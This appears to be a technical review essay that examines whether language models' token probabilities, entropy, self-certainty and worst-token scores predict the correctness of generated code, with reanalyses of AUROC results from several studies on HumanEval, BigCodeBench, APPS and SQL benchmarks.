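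Zenn and Geiping also found that the correlation tended to be higher for prompts that the model answered correctly more often, though with a lot of variation. This would be expected if programs that follow the model's usual approach to a problem get higher likelihoods, whether or not that approach works. Suppose a model solves half the problems in 80% of its attempts and the other half in 20%, and the most likely program always follows the more common approach. Picking by likelihood would then solve all of the first half and none of the second, for a total of 50%, the same as picking at random. Likelihood would help only if the usual approach were right on more than half of such problems.

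Zenn and Geiping's ICML abstract is more favourable to likelihood overall. They report that more probable answers are often more correct, depending on the task, model and decoding method. However, they also report that keeping the most probable of several samples often produces answers that are more probable but less correct than those from ordinary low-temperature sampling.

Likelihood did not improve voting either. In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, a model answers a question many times and the most common final answer wins. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting each vote by the answer's probability often made voting less accurate. They suggest this is because probability has no consistent link to correctness among answers to the same prompt. Weighting may also count probability twice, because a more probable answer already turns up more often and so gets more votes. These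 tests did not involve code, where voting is harder because two correct programs seldom have the same text.

### A multiple-choice test with results far below chance

The worst results for likelihood come from *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025). The paper mainly tested whether a model's internal activations indicate correctness, and likelihood was one of the baselines.

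Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and OpenCoder-8B each received a programming task with four candidate programs, one correct and three incorrect. The model only computed the probability of the tokens in these prewritten programs, and the program with the highest length-normalised likelihood counted as its choice.

| Model | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7% | 21.3% |
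| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0% | 36.8% |
| CodeLlama | 4.8% | 21.3% |
| OpenCoder | 6.4% | 36.5% |
| Random choice | 27.5% | 30.6% |

A random choice among four programs should be correct 25% of the time. The random choices in the table did slightly better by luck, which is unsurprising with 367 BigCodeBench tasks and 121 HumanEval tasks. On HumanEval, choosing the program with the highest likelihood did somewhat better than 25% for two models and slightly worse for two. On BigCodeBench, the correct program had the highest likelihood in only about 18 to 23 of the 367 tasks, compared with about 92 expected by chance.

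Random guessing would do better than this, so likelihood must be correlated with some other difference between the correct and incorrect options. The test's design suggests that the difference might be who wrote the program, because the correct option was always the benchmark's own reference solution, while language models had written all the incorrect ones. A score that simply favored programs written by language models would therefore choose a wrong answer every time.

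Likelihood plausibly measures this in part. Language models trained on similar data tend to write in similar ways, so one model is likely to find another's program easy to predict. Ribeiro and colleagues show two programs for the HumanEval problem about odd numbers in even positions, which Codex solved 17% of the time. The incorrect program is a loop that checks the odd positions instead of the even ones and stores its total in a variable called `sum_of_odd_elements`. The correct program is a single dense line. CodeLlama gives the incorrect program the higher probability. The long variable name appears three times and is easy to predict the second and third times, which raises the average token likelihood whether or not the loop is right.

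The choice of tasks may also have contributed. The BigCodeBench test used only the 457 tasks, out of 1,140, that Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had all failed. The programs that language models tend to write for these tasks are wrong, so likelihood should do badly even if every candidate had the same style. The HumanEval tasks were selected much less strictly. Three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, made ten attempts each, and a task qualified if at least three of the 30 attempts failed. The small models also sampled at a temperature of 1, so their failing programs probably contained more improbable tokens. Either difference could explain why the HumanEval results are closer to chance.

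Ribeiro and colleagues do not test the effect of authorship. They say the candidates in their two experiments came from different sources, which may partly explain differences in how well their internal-activation method carries over to new data. A test of authorship could replace each reference solution with a correct program written by a language model. If likelihood's score then rose to 25% or more, style would be the main reason for the low scores. For the BigCodeBench tasks, the correct programs would have to come from other models or further attempts, since all the attempts used in the test failed. Until someone runs this test, the 5% figures are poor evidence about how well likelihood separates correct from incorrect programs by the same author.

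### Ranking a model's own programs

The second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues avoids this problem because each model ranked only its own programs. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 1. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the chosen program passed and, for HumanEval, the pass rate of a single program written at a temperature of 0.2.

| Model | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, likelihood | HumanEval, one program at 0.2 | BigCodeBench, random | BigCodeBench, likelihood |
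|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On BigCodeBench, likelihood was now about as good as a random pick, doing better or worse by only two to four tasks out of 367. This is consistent with authorship having caused much of the earlier deficit, but it doesn't prove it, because there were also ten candidates instead of four. Often none of them was correct, which limited how much the choice could affect the result.

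On HumanEval, picking programs by likelihood solved 19 more tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder, a gain of almost 16 points. Results for the other three models changed by at most about four points, or five tasks, and two of the three got worse.

For all four models, a single program sampled at temperature 0.2 passed more often than the most likely of ten sampled at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-Coder's large gain from choosing the most likely program mostly made up for the accuracy lost at the higher temperature. In this experiment, a user who couldn't run tests would have done better to generate one program at the lower temperature. Choosing among samples did help Codex-S, but there were 100 samples to choose from, and they were generated at a temperature below 1.

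### Self-certainty

A different token-probability score has done better at choosing among samples. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, propose measuring how far the model's distribution at each position is from a uniform one. For a response of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score is

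$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log\big(V\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Self-certainty is zero if every token is equally probable at every position, and it rises as the distributions become more concentrated. Entropy also depends on the whole distribution, but it weights each token by its probability, so very improbable tokens hardly affect it. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how small the smallest probabilities are.

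Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 in one distribution and 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001 in another. The top token is equally probable in both, and the entropies are similar, at 0.17 and 0.14 nats, but the self-certainty is 2.1 in the first and 4.1 in the second.

Kang and colleagues tested the score on three sets of maths problems and two coding benchmarks. Only one of the coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, involves writing programs. In the other, CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of a given Python program. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated up to 64 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.6.

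On the maths problems, picking by self-certainty usually became more accurate with more candidates, whereas picking by perplexity sometimes became less accurate. On the MATH benchmark, the first valid answer was right 49% of the time. Picking by perplexity gave 53.3% with 8 candidates and 52.0% with 64, while self-certainty gave 54.6% and 56.7%. With more candidates, the best score tends to be more extreme, so any flaw in the score matters more. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity favoured long responses and responses that never reached an answer, often because they had become repetitive or stopped early.

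Their histograms for MATH show that self-certainty separates right from wrong responses better than perplexity does, but the histograms pool responses to many questions. Average self-certainty also fell as the problems got harder, for both right and wrong responses, so difficulty may account for part of the separation. The selection results are stronger evidence because they compare answers to the same question.

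Majority voting still beat self-certainty where answers were short enough to count, scoring 50.4% against 45.8% on CRUXEval-O with 64 candidates. Kang and colleagues combined the two by ranking the $N$ responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank $r$ a vote of $(N - r + 1)^p$, where $p$ sets how much the ranking matters. In one of their examples, six responses to a shopping problem have the answers 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50, from most to least certain. The right answer is 64. Self-certainty alone picks 12.5 and a majority vote picks 50, but the combined method with $p = 1$ picks 64, which gets a total of 9 against 6 for each of the others. With the best setting of $p$, the combined method scored 51.2% on CRUXEval-O.

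Ranking by perplexity can also help this kind of vote, though the gain is small. In a single trial on the hardest MATH problems, it raised accuracy from 38.0% to 38.6%, compared with 39.4% for self-certainty. Zenn and Geiping also found a positive link on this type of problem.

LiveCodeBench is the only one of the five benchmarks that tests the choice between programs. These are the percentages of problems solved:

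| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled program | 18.1 | 52.1 |
| Greedy decoding | 19.1 | 52.1 |
| Highest self-certainty of 8 | 21.2 | 54.7 |
| Highest self-certainty of 64 | 21.9 | 55.4 |

Choosing by self-certainty scored three to four points higher than a single sampled program for both models, and also beat greedy decoding. Most of the gain came from the first eight candidates. Kang and colleagues do not report a result for perplexity on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether ordinary likelihood would have done as well. On CRUXEval-O, the results for self-certainty and perplexity were less than one point apart.

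## Does one uncertain token say more than the average?

In most tests that compare programs across problems, scores based on a few of the most uncertain tokens predict correctness better than averages over all tokens. The AUROC rises by more than 0.15 in some settings and not at all in others. A single token is less reliable than a handful. The usual explanation is that these scores pick up mistakes that an average hides, but it is unclear whether this is why they work.

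### How an average hides one token

If a program's correctness depends on a few tokens, averaging over hundreds of routine ones dilutes the evidence. Gros and Devanbu (2025) give an example in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*. A HumanEval+ problem asks for a number's digits to be shifted in a circle, or reversed if the shift is greater than the number of digits. GPT-4o's solution was correct except that it used `>=` instead of `>`. *Code Is More Than Text* calls code's sensitivity to such slips "token fragility" and contrasts it with ordinary language, where readers can usually still understand a sentence with one wrong word.

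Suppose a program has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99. Lowering the probability of one decisive token to 0.40 adds 0.91 nats to the summed NLL but raises the mean only from 0.010 to 0.015. Lowering five tokens to 0.40 raises the mean to 0.033, even if all five are harmless choices of variable names.

| 200-token program | Mean NLL | Lowest token probability | Mean of the five highest NLLs |
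|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| One decisive token at 0.40 | 0.015 | 0.40 | 0.191 |
| Five harmless tokens at 0.40 | 0.033 | 0.40 | 0.916 |

Small differences among routine tokens can also outweigh the decisive token in the average. If all 200 tokens had a probability of 0.985, the mean NLL would again be 0.015, although no single token was very uncertain.

The lowest token probability and the mean of the five highest NLLs both clearly separate the program with one decisive doubtful token from the program with no doubtful tokens. But neither score ranks the program with the decisive token as worse than the one with five harmless doubtful tokens. The lowest probability is the same for both, and the mean of the five highest NLLs ranks the harmless program as worse.

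Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, made the dilution argument for models that translate requests to a digital assistant into short programs. They found that using the lowest token probability instead of the mean reduced calibration error from 17% to 6% for one model and from 18% to 8% for another, but left it at about 5.5% for the third. However, a better-calibrated score does not necessarily rank outputs better. Gros and Devanbu also found the minimum better calibrated than the mean, but the two were essentially equivalent after Platt scaling.

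### How much of a failing program is wrong

Gros and Devanbu also measured how many tokens must change to fix a failing program. They collected failing programs from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then gave two stronger models the failed tests and, where available, a correct solution. The stronger models tried to repair each program with as few changes as possible, and the researchers kept the smallest repair that passed.

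On HumanEval+, these repairs changed an average of 7.5 tokens in GPT-4o's programs (16% of the program) and 6.7 in Qwen2.5-Coder's (14%). On LiveCodeBench, they changed an average of 97 (46%) and 69 (43%), respectively. Smaller repairs may exist. But the stronger models failed to repair more than half of GPT-4o's failing LiveCodeBench programs, and these may need larger changes.

A single wrong token therefore accounts for some failures in short functions, but not for a typical failure on a contest problem. If worst-token scores worked only by detecting isolated slips, they should help most on short functions, but the results below mostly show the opposite.

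### Worst-token scores against averages

*Code Is More Than Text* compares three ways of using token entropy. The table gives the AUROC for each model, averaged over the two APPS sets, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | Mean entropy | Highest entropy | Mean of the five highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
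| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.483 | 0.542 | 0.588 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.655 |

The mean of the five highest token entropies predicts correctness better than the mean over all tokens in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain is largest on APPS Introductory (0.149) and smallest on MBPP (0.053).

The single highest entropy does much less well. It beats the mean in 14 of the 20 combinations, and its average advantage is only 0.02. A program's most uncertain token may be a harmless choice, and averaging five makes the score less dependent on any one token. The AUROC rises steadily as the number of tokens goes from one to five, then levels off. It must eventually fall, because averaging every token gives the mean entropy. The researchers seem to have chosen five after seeing results on these same benchmarks, so 0.655 may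 be slightly too high.

The advantage also appears in other programming languages. On HumanEval-X, the mean of the five highest token entropies gives Qwen3-Coder-30B an AUROC of 0.648 in C++, 0.690 in Java, 0.673 in Go and 0.625 in JavaScript. These are 0.04 to 0.16 higher than with mean entropy. The single highest entropy does almost as well in all four languages. The size of each gain is uncertain because the model probably fails few of these problems, but every language shows a gain.

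Bouchard and colleagues got better results from a single token. Their minimum entropy-based score had the highest AUROC of five token-probability scores in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the lowest token probability had the highest in two more. These are the averages over their five models:

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
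| Lowest token probability | 0.752 | 0.641 | 0.644 |
| Average entropy-based score | 0.717 | 0.584 | 0.615 |
| Minimum entropy-based score | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |

On Python, the gain from using the minimum was largest for the two models with the highest pass rates. It is not clear why one token was enough here but not in *Code Is More Than Text*. The two studies used different models, mostly different problems and different versions of entropy.

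### Comments and code

*Code Is More Than Text* prompts models for code with "brief comments", so the programs contain English as well as code. For Qwen3-14B, the mean of the five highest token entropies predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.728 over all tokens, 0.716 over code tokens alone and 0.375 over comment tokens alone. The last figure is below 0.5, which means that failing programs tend to have lower entropy than working ones on this measure when only comments are counted.

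A comment can begin with "Check", "Compare" or "Loop over" whether or not the code below it is right. That could explain an AUROC near 0.5 for the entropy of comments, but not one as low as 0.375. Perhaps the model's comments on hard problems repeat the wording of the problem statement, which makes them predictable, while its comments on easy problems describe the steps more freely. Or it may write fewer comments on hard problems, leaving fewer places where the entropy could be high. The paper tests neither explanation.

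Dropping comments lowers the AUROC by 0.012, even though the entropy of comments is misleading in general. This may be because a comment token affects the all-token score only if it is among the five most uncertain in the whole program. Comments often describe what the next few lines will do, so these highly uncertain tokens may mark points where the model was choosing an approach.

The simpler explanation is chance. HumanEval makes up a quarter of the average, and Qwen3-14B failed only 19 HumanEval problems. A change of 0.05 in the HumanEval AUROC would produce the whole difference.

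### Program length as another explanation

Worst-token scores depend on program length. If each token has a 1% chance of being uncertain, a 50-token program has about a 40% chance of containing at least one uncertain token, and a 300-token program has a 95% chance. Longer programs therefore tend to get worse scores even when they are correct. Since harder problems often need longer programs, these scores may predict correctness well partly because they reflect length. Averaging over tokens removes most of this length effect.

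Results for SQL suggest that length can matter a lot. *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) compared ways of combining token probabilities on two sets of database questions, Spider and the harder BIRD. The probabilities came from four language models, not always the ones that wrote the queries. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Score | Spider | BIRD |
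|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole query | 0.779 | 0.745 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.584 | 0.679 |

The probability of the whole query, with no correction for length, did best for every model on both benchmarks. This score and length-normalised likelihood rank queries of equal length the same way, so the difference in their results must come entirely from pairs of unequal length, where the uncorrected score tends to favour the shorter query. The lowest token probability beat length-normalised likelihood for all four models on Spider, but for only one on BIRD.

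Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from summed log-probability, but they were choosing among programs for the same problem, so differences in length couldn't reflect differences in problem difficulty.

Researchers could easily test whether length also explains the gains in Python. They could calculate the AUROC for program length alone, or compare only programs of similar length, and see how much of the worst-token advantage remains.

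### The least confident tenth

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested a worst-token score, the average of the lowest tenth of a program's token probabilities. This score depends much less on length, because longer programs contribute more tokens to that tenth. The first two columns of figures give the averages they reported for passing and failing programs. The last two give rough AUROC estimates based on their reported means and standard deviations, assuming that scores in both groups are normally distributed.

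| Benchmark | Model | Passing | Failing | AUROC, lowest tenth | AUROC, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeLlama | 0.703 | 0.651 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.642 | 0.607 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| | OpenCoder | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.619 | 0.559 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.609 | 0.589 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
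| | OpenCoder | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.480 | 0.439 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Passing programs have a higher average than failing ones in every row, but the two groups overlap heavily. The gap is statistically significant for all four models on HumanEval+ and for two on MBPP+. By these estimates, using the lowest tenth of tokens instead of all of them helps a little on HumanEval+ but not on MBPP+.

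The gaps between working and failing programs are much larger than with average confidence, but so is the variation within each group. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the gap grows from 0.006 to 0.052, while the standard deviations grow from about 0.013 to about 0.08. Averaging over routine tokens shrinks the differences among working programs as well as the gap between working and failing ones, so removing those tokens helps less than the dilution argument suggests.

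The lowest tenth also barely predicts whether an individual program will pass. After Platt scaling, it reduced the Brier score on MBPP+ by only 0.4% for both CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, compared with predicting the overall pass rate every time. The top tenth of entropies reduced it by 0.8%.

These results look worse than those for the five highest entropies, possibly for several reasons. Averaging over a tenth of the tokens can hide one decisive, uncertain token. In a 200-token program, a tenth is 20 tokens, and one token at 0.40 with 19 at 0.99 still gives an average of 0.96. The models are also smaller and mostly older, and the benchmarks are versions of the two on which the five highest entropies gained least. A score that uses a fixed share of the tokens also gains little predictive power from program length.

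### Free choices and confident mistakes

A token may be uncertain only because several options would be acceptable. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that a model has many options when it names a new variable, so even a good name can have a low probability. Entropy can make this problem worse. An even split between `>` and `>=` has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while an even split among twenty suitable names has an entropy of 3.0 nats. A score based on the highest entropies would flag the harmless choice of name instead of the operator, which decides whether the program works.

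Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted every token with a probability below 0.694 in three faulty Codex programs. One program was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer. They highlighted correct words such as `if`, `else` and `return` in that program, but not the zero. In another program, they highlighted one of two errors, along with a comment and a correct line. In a trial with 30 programmers, this kind of highlighting was no more helpful than no highlighting.

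The third program had several errors that the highlighting missed. Codex used `end` as a keyword, didn't capitalise `True` and `False`, and named the function `is_ugly` instead of the required `isUgly`. All of this would be normal in Ruby. The highlighting did mark `def` at the start of the function, so Codex may have been uncertain about how to begin and then continued confidently in the wrong language.

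A model computes each token's probability given everything it has already written, so one mistake can lead it to assign high probabilities to the mistakes that follow. Suppose a model starts on a wrong approach with a token at 0.40 and then continues it for 60 more tokens at 0.99 each. All 61 tokens need replacing, but only the first has a low probability. A worst-token score would flag this program, but token probability would be a poor guide to which parts to change.

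This could explain how worst-token scores can predict failure on contest problems, where large parts of the program are often wrong. It also fits Gros and Devanbu's finding that token probability barely helps locate errors. They calculated AUROC for tokens instead of programs, checking whether the tokens a repair kept had higher probabilities than those it changed. The AUROC was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

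*AdaDec* (2025) gives some evidence that errors are more likely where a model is uncertain. The study gave models the beginning of a reference solution and checked how highly they ranked the next reference token. That token tended to rank lower where entropy was higher. But a reference solution is only one way to write a program, so the same pattern would appear if the models were choosing among several correct tokens.

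A model can also make the decisive mistake with high confidence, and then no way of combining token probabilities will reveal it. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that some of their models were overconfident about common symbols such as parentheses, `=` and `>`. Other confident errors came from mixing up functions with similar names, such as `AttendeeListHasRecipient` and `AttendeeListHasRecipientConstraint`. If a model misreads the problem, every token of its program can be highly probable.

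*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) describes a way to reduce both dilution and the effect of free choices in SQL without relying on the worst token. The method leaves out tokens that can't affect the result, such as extra spaces and optional keywords, and adds together the probabilities of equivalent options. If a model gives `!=` a probability of 0.50 and the equivalent `<>` 0.45, the combined probability is 0.95, and the position no longer looks uncertain. With these changes, a plain average was the most stable way to combine the tokens, and the calibration error was up to 16% lower than with existing methods. The method would be harder to apply to Python, where a variable can have almost any name and one algorithm can take many forms.

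## Does the signal weaken as models become more capable?

The signal weakens in some model families, but there is no general rule. Among Google's Gemini 2.5 models, average likelihood is much worse at separating working Python programs from failing ones for the strongest model than for the weakest, and the gap is too large to be chance. But some open models with nearly equal pass rates show almost as large a gap in signal strength, and in that group the model with the highest average pass rate has one of the stronger signals.

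### What "more capable" can mean

Newer models often have more parameters, solve more problems and are trained differently, so the effect of one change is easily mistaken for the effect of another.

Model size and pass rate do not always rise together among the open models in *Code Is More Than Text*. Qwen3-32B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, but their pass rates are within four percentage points of each other on all four benchmarks. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a version specialised for code, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token, yet it has a higher pass rate than both on three of the four. Comparing the signal in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B therefore mostly reflects differences in size and training, and gives little evidence about whether the signal changes with pass rate.

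Differences between the Gemini models are harder to interpret because Google has not published the models' parameter counts, and the models may also differ in training. Comparing them can show how the signal changes as the pass rate rises within a product line, but not what caused the change.

### Five closed models

The table combines the pass rates that Bouchard and colleagues report with the AUROC of length-normalised likelihood for each model.

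| Model | Python: pass rate | Python: AUROC | Java: pass rate | Java: AUROC | SQL: pass rate | SQL: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.761 | 48% | 0.637 | 24% | 0.658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.691 | 51% | 0.551 | 45% | 0.554 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.580 | 53% | 0.588 | 45% | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 0.757 | 56% | 0.572 | 21% | 0.678 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.729 | 57% | 0.638 | 29% | 0.646 |

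On Python, the AUROC falls at each step from Flash-Lite to Flash to Pro. The same happens with the probability margin, which is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Its AUROC falls from 0.762 to 0.668 to 0.554. The AUROC of the average entropy-based score falls from 0.774 to 0.695 to 0.582, so the decline doesn't depend on which average is used.

Before reading much into any of these gaps, it helps to know how large a gap chance could produce. If a score has no link to correctness, every ordering of the programs is equally likely, and the standard error of the AUROC is

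$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ programs pass and $n_2$ fail. The formula comes from the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is equivalent to the AUROC. It is exact only at an AUROC of 0.5 with no ties, but it is a reasonable guide for the values in this table.

Pro solved about 960 of the 1,055 Python problems and failed about 95, so its standard error is 0.031. For Flash, with about 137 failures, it is 0.026, and for Flash-Lite, with about 348, it is 0.019. The standard error of a gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The gap of 0.181 between Flash-Lite and Pro has a standard error of 0.036, so it is five standard errors wide. Flash and Pro are 2.7 standard errors apart, and Flash-Lite and Flash just over two. These calculations treat the errors in the models' estimates as independent, but all the models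 attempted the same problems, so some of the errors probably cancel and the gaps may be more certain than these figures suggest.

The SQL results also suggest that the signal is weaker in more capable models, but with less certainty. Flash-Lite's AUROC is 0.129 higher than Pro's, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. Because Pro fails more than half of the SQL problems, a shortage of failures can't explain its low AUROC. On Java, AUROC doesn't fall steadily as capability increases. Flash-Lite has the highest AUROC of the three Gemini models, but Pro's is slightly higher than Flash's.

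Pro's AUROC also stays low whatever its pass rate. It is 0.580 on Python, where Pro solves 91% of the problems, and 0.588 on Java, where it solves 53%. If a high pass rate weakened the signal, Pro's AUROC should have been noticeably higher on Java and SQL. The weak signal looks more like a property of the model, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

The GPT-4o pair is often a tempting counterexample, because the larger model has the higher AUROC on Java. It has the lower one on Python and SQL. None of the three gaps reaches two standard errors:

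| Benchmark | GPT-4o minus GPT-4o-mini, AUROC | Standard error of the gap | Difference in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | −0.028 | 0.025 | 5 points |
| Java | +0.066 | 0.042 | 1 point |
| SQL | −0.032 | 0.058 | 8 points |

The two models' pass rates are also too close, especially on Java, to test the effect of capability well. Their results are compatible with a modest decline in the signal, no change or a modest improvement.

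Across all five models, the correlation between pass rate and AUROC is −0.81 on Python, −0.03 on Java and −0.99 on SQL. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so only the SQL result is significant. It depends heavily on Pro and Flash, which both solve 45% of the SQL problems and have AUROCs near 0.54, while the other three models solve 21% to 29% and have AUROCs near 0.66. Pro and Flash belong to the same family, so their lower AUROCs could just as well come from something else they share as from their higher pass rates.

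### Open models with similar pass rates

By contrast, the five models in *Code Is More Than Text* have fairly similar pass rates but very different AUROCs. The next table shows averages over the two APPS sets and MBPP, and the last column gives the average over all four benchmarks, including HumanEval.

| Model | Pass rate, without HumanEval | AUROC of mean entropy, without HumanEval | AUROC of mean entropy, all four |
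|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 49.6% | 0.637 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.1% | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.5% | 0.637 | 0.657 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 45.5% | 0.518 | 0.483 |
| Devstral-Small | 38.7% | 0.526 | 0.547 |

HumanEval is worth leaving out because these models fail so few of its problems. Qwen3-Coder-30B failed only nine of the 164, so its AUROC of 0.581 has a standard error of 0.10, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.78. A plain average over four benchmarks gives this estimate the same weight as one from 1,000 APPS problems.

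Without HumanEval, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-14B have the same average AUROC, and the other three models are close to chance. The standard error of each average is only about 0.013, so the split between the two groups is real for these benchmarks. But the split doesn't follow pass rate, since the model that solves the most problems is in the better group and the one that solves the second most is in the worse group. The correlation between pass rate and average AUROC is 0.44, which is far from significant with five models.

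The most striking comparison is between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | Pass rate, 14B | Pass rate, 32B | AUROC of mean entropy, 14B | AUROC of mean entropy, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS Introductory | 56.6% | 58.9% | 0.694 | 0.450 |
| APPS Interview | 28.6% | 27.3% | 0.691 | 0.532 |
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 87.8% | 0.715 | 0.490 |
| MBPP | 54.2% | 58.0% | 0.526 | 0.544 |

On APPS Introductory, the larger model's AUROC is 0.244 lower than the smaller model's, a gap of about nine standard errors. The gap is between five and six standard errors on APPS Interview and a little over two on HumanEval. On MBPP there is no difference, but the smaller model's AUROC was already near chance.

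The pass rate hardly rose, so a higher pass rate can't explain the difference. The difference could come from size, training, or some detail of how the researchers ran the two models. Two models are not enough to establish a trend with size, particularly when DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which is much smaller than Qwen3-32B, also scores near chance. To isolate size, researchers would need several models with different parameter counts and the same training recipe.

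### A positive trend across benchmarks

At first glance, the best evidence that the signal does not weaken comes from Zenn and Geiping. For each combination of model, decoding method and benchmark, they plotted accuracy against the correlation between log-probability and correctness. Combinations with higher accuracy tended to have stronger correlations, and the two quantities correlated at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. They conclude that a model may need to be accurate enough at a task before anyone can use its probabilities to improve it without outside checking.

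The trouble is that the plots mix six benchmarks, and the points cluster by benchmark. A benchmark can have both high accuracy and a strong correlation for reasons unrelated to how capable the models are. Consider two invented benchmarks with three models each:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the three models | Correlation between log-probability and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 35%, 40% | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 |
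| B | 70%, 75%, 80% | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 |

Within each benchmark, the signal weakens with every increase in model accuracy. When all six points are pooled, however, accuracy and signal strength have a correlation of 0.93, because the difference between the benchmarks hides the decline within each one.

A similar effect could explain much of Zenn and Geiping's trend. The correlation is strongest on MATH500 for nearly all their models, and base models consistently have negative correlations on IFEval. These differences between benchmarks would remain even if every model had the same ability.

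The number of points also makes the trend look better supported than it is. The decoding method hardly affects the correlation, so the eight points for each model on each benchmark, one per method, are nearly duplicates. The seven base models and six benchmarks give at most 42 meaningfully different combinations, and those from the same benchmark are still similar to one another.

Part of the trend may also come from how Zenn and Geiping measure the correlation. They average answers within ten bins, so random variation in the bins' accuracy lowers the correlation, especially when overall accuracy is low. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.60 on a benchmark with 500 answers. If the scores follow bell curves, the binned correlation should be about 0.8 when half the answers are right but only about 0.6 when a tenth are right, even though the score separates right from wrong answers equally well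 in both cases. Above 50% accuracy the effect reverses, so it would mainly exaggerate a positive trend among weak models.

A fairer test would compare models on one benchmark at a time. Zenn and Geiping's main chart averages over model sizes for HumanEval, the only code benchmark in the study, so it doesn't show whether the signal is stronger at 8 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. The largest Qwen3 model in the study has 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments turn off the mode in which these models write out their reasoning before answering. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against the signal weakening in much stronger coding models.

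The study's correlations were more consistently positive for post-trained models than for base models, even though researchers usually expect base models to be better calibrated. This suggests that post-training doesn't always destroy the link.

### Do worst-token scores hold up better?

They do for the Gemini models on Python. The table compares the AUROC of likelihood with that of two scores that use only the least certain token.

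| Benchmark | Score | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Length-normalised likelihood | 0.761 | 0.691 | 0.580 |
| | Lowest token probability | 0.783 | 0.773 | 0.762 |
| | Minimum entropy-based score | 0.797 | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| SQL | Length-normalised likelihood | 0.658 | 0.554 | 0.529 |
| | Lowest token probability | 0.641 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| | Minimum entropy-based score | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.623 |

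On Python, the minimum entropy-based score is only 0.027 lower for Pro than for Flash-Lite, less than one standard error. Its advantage over likelihood grows from 0.036 for Flash-Lite to 0.190 for Pro. In this family, the least certain token keeps most of its information even though the average weakens.

On SQL, the same score falls by 0.089, a smaller drop than for likelihood. With only 270 problems, that is about 1.6 standard errors, so the true decline could be small or zero. The lowest token probability falls by only 0.039. On Java, the minimum entropy-based score falls from 0.674 to 0.644, which could also easily be due to chance.

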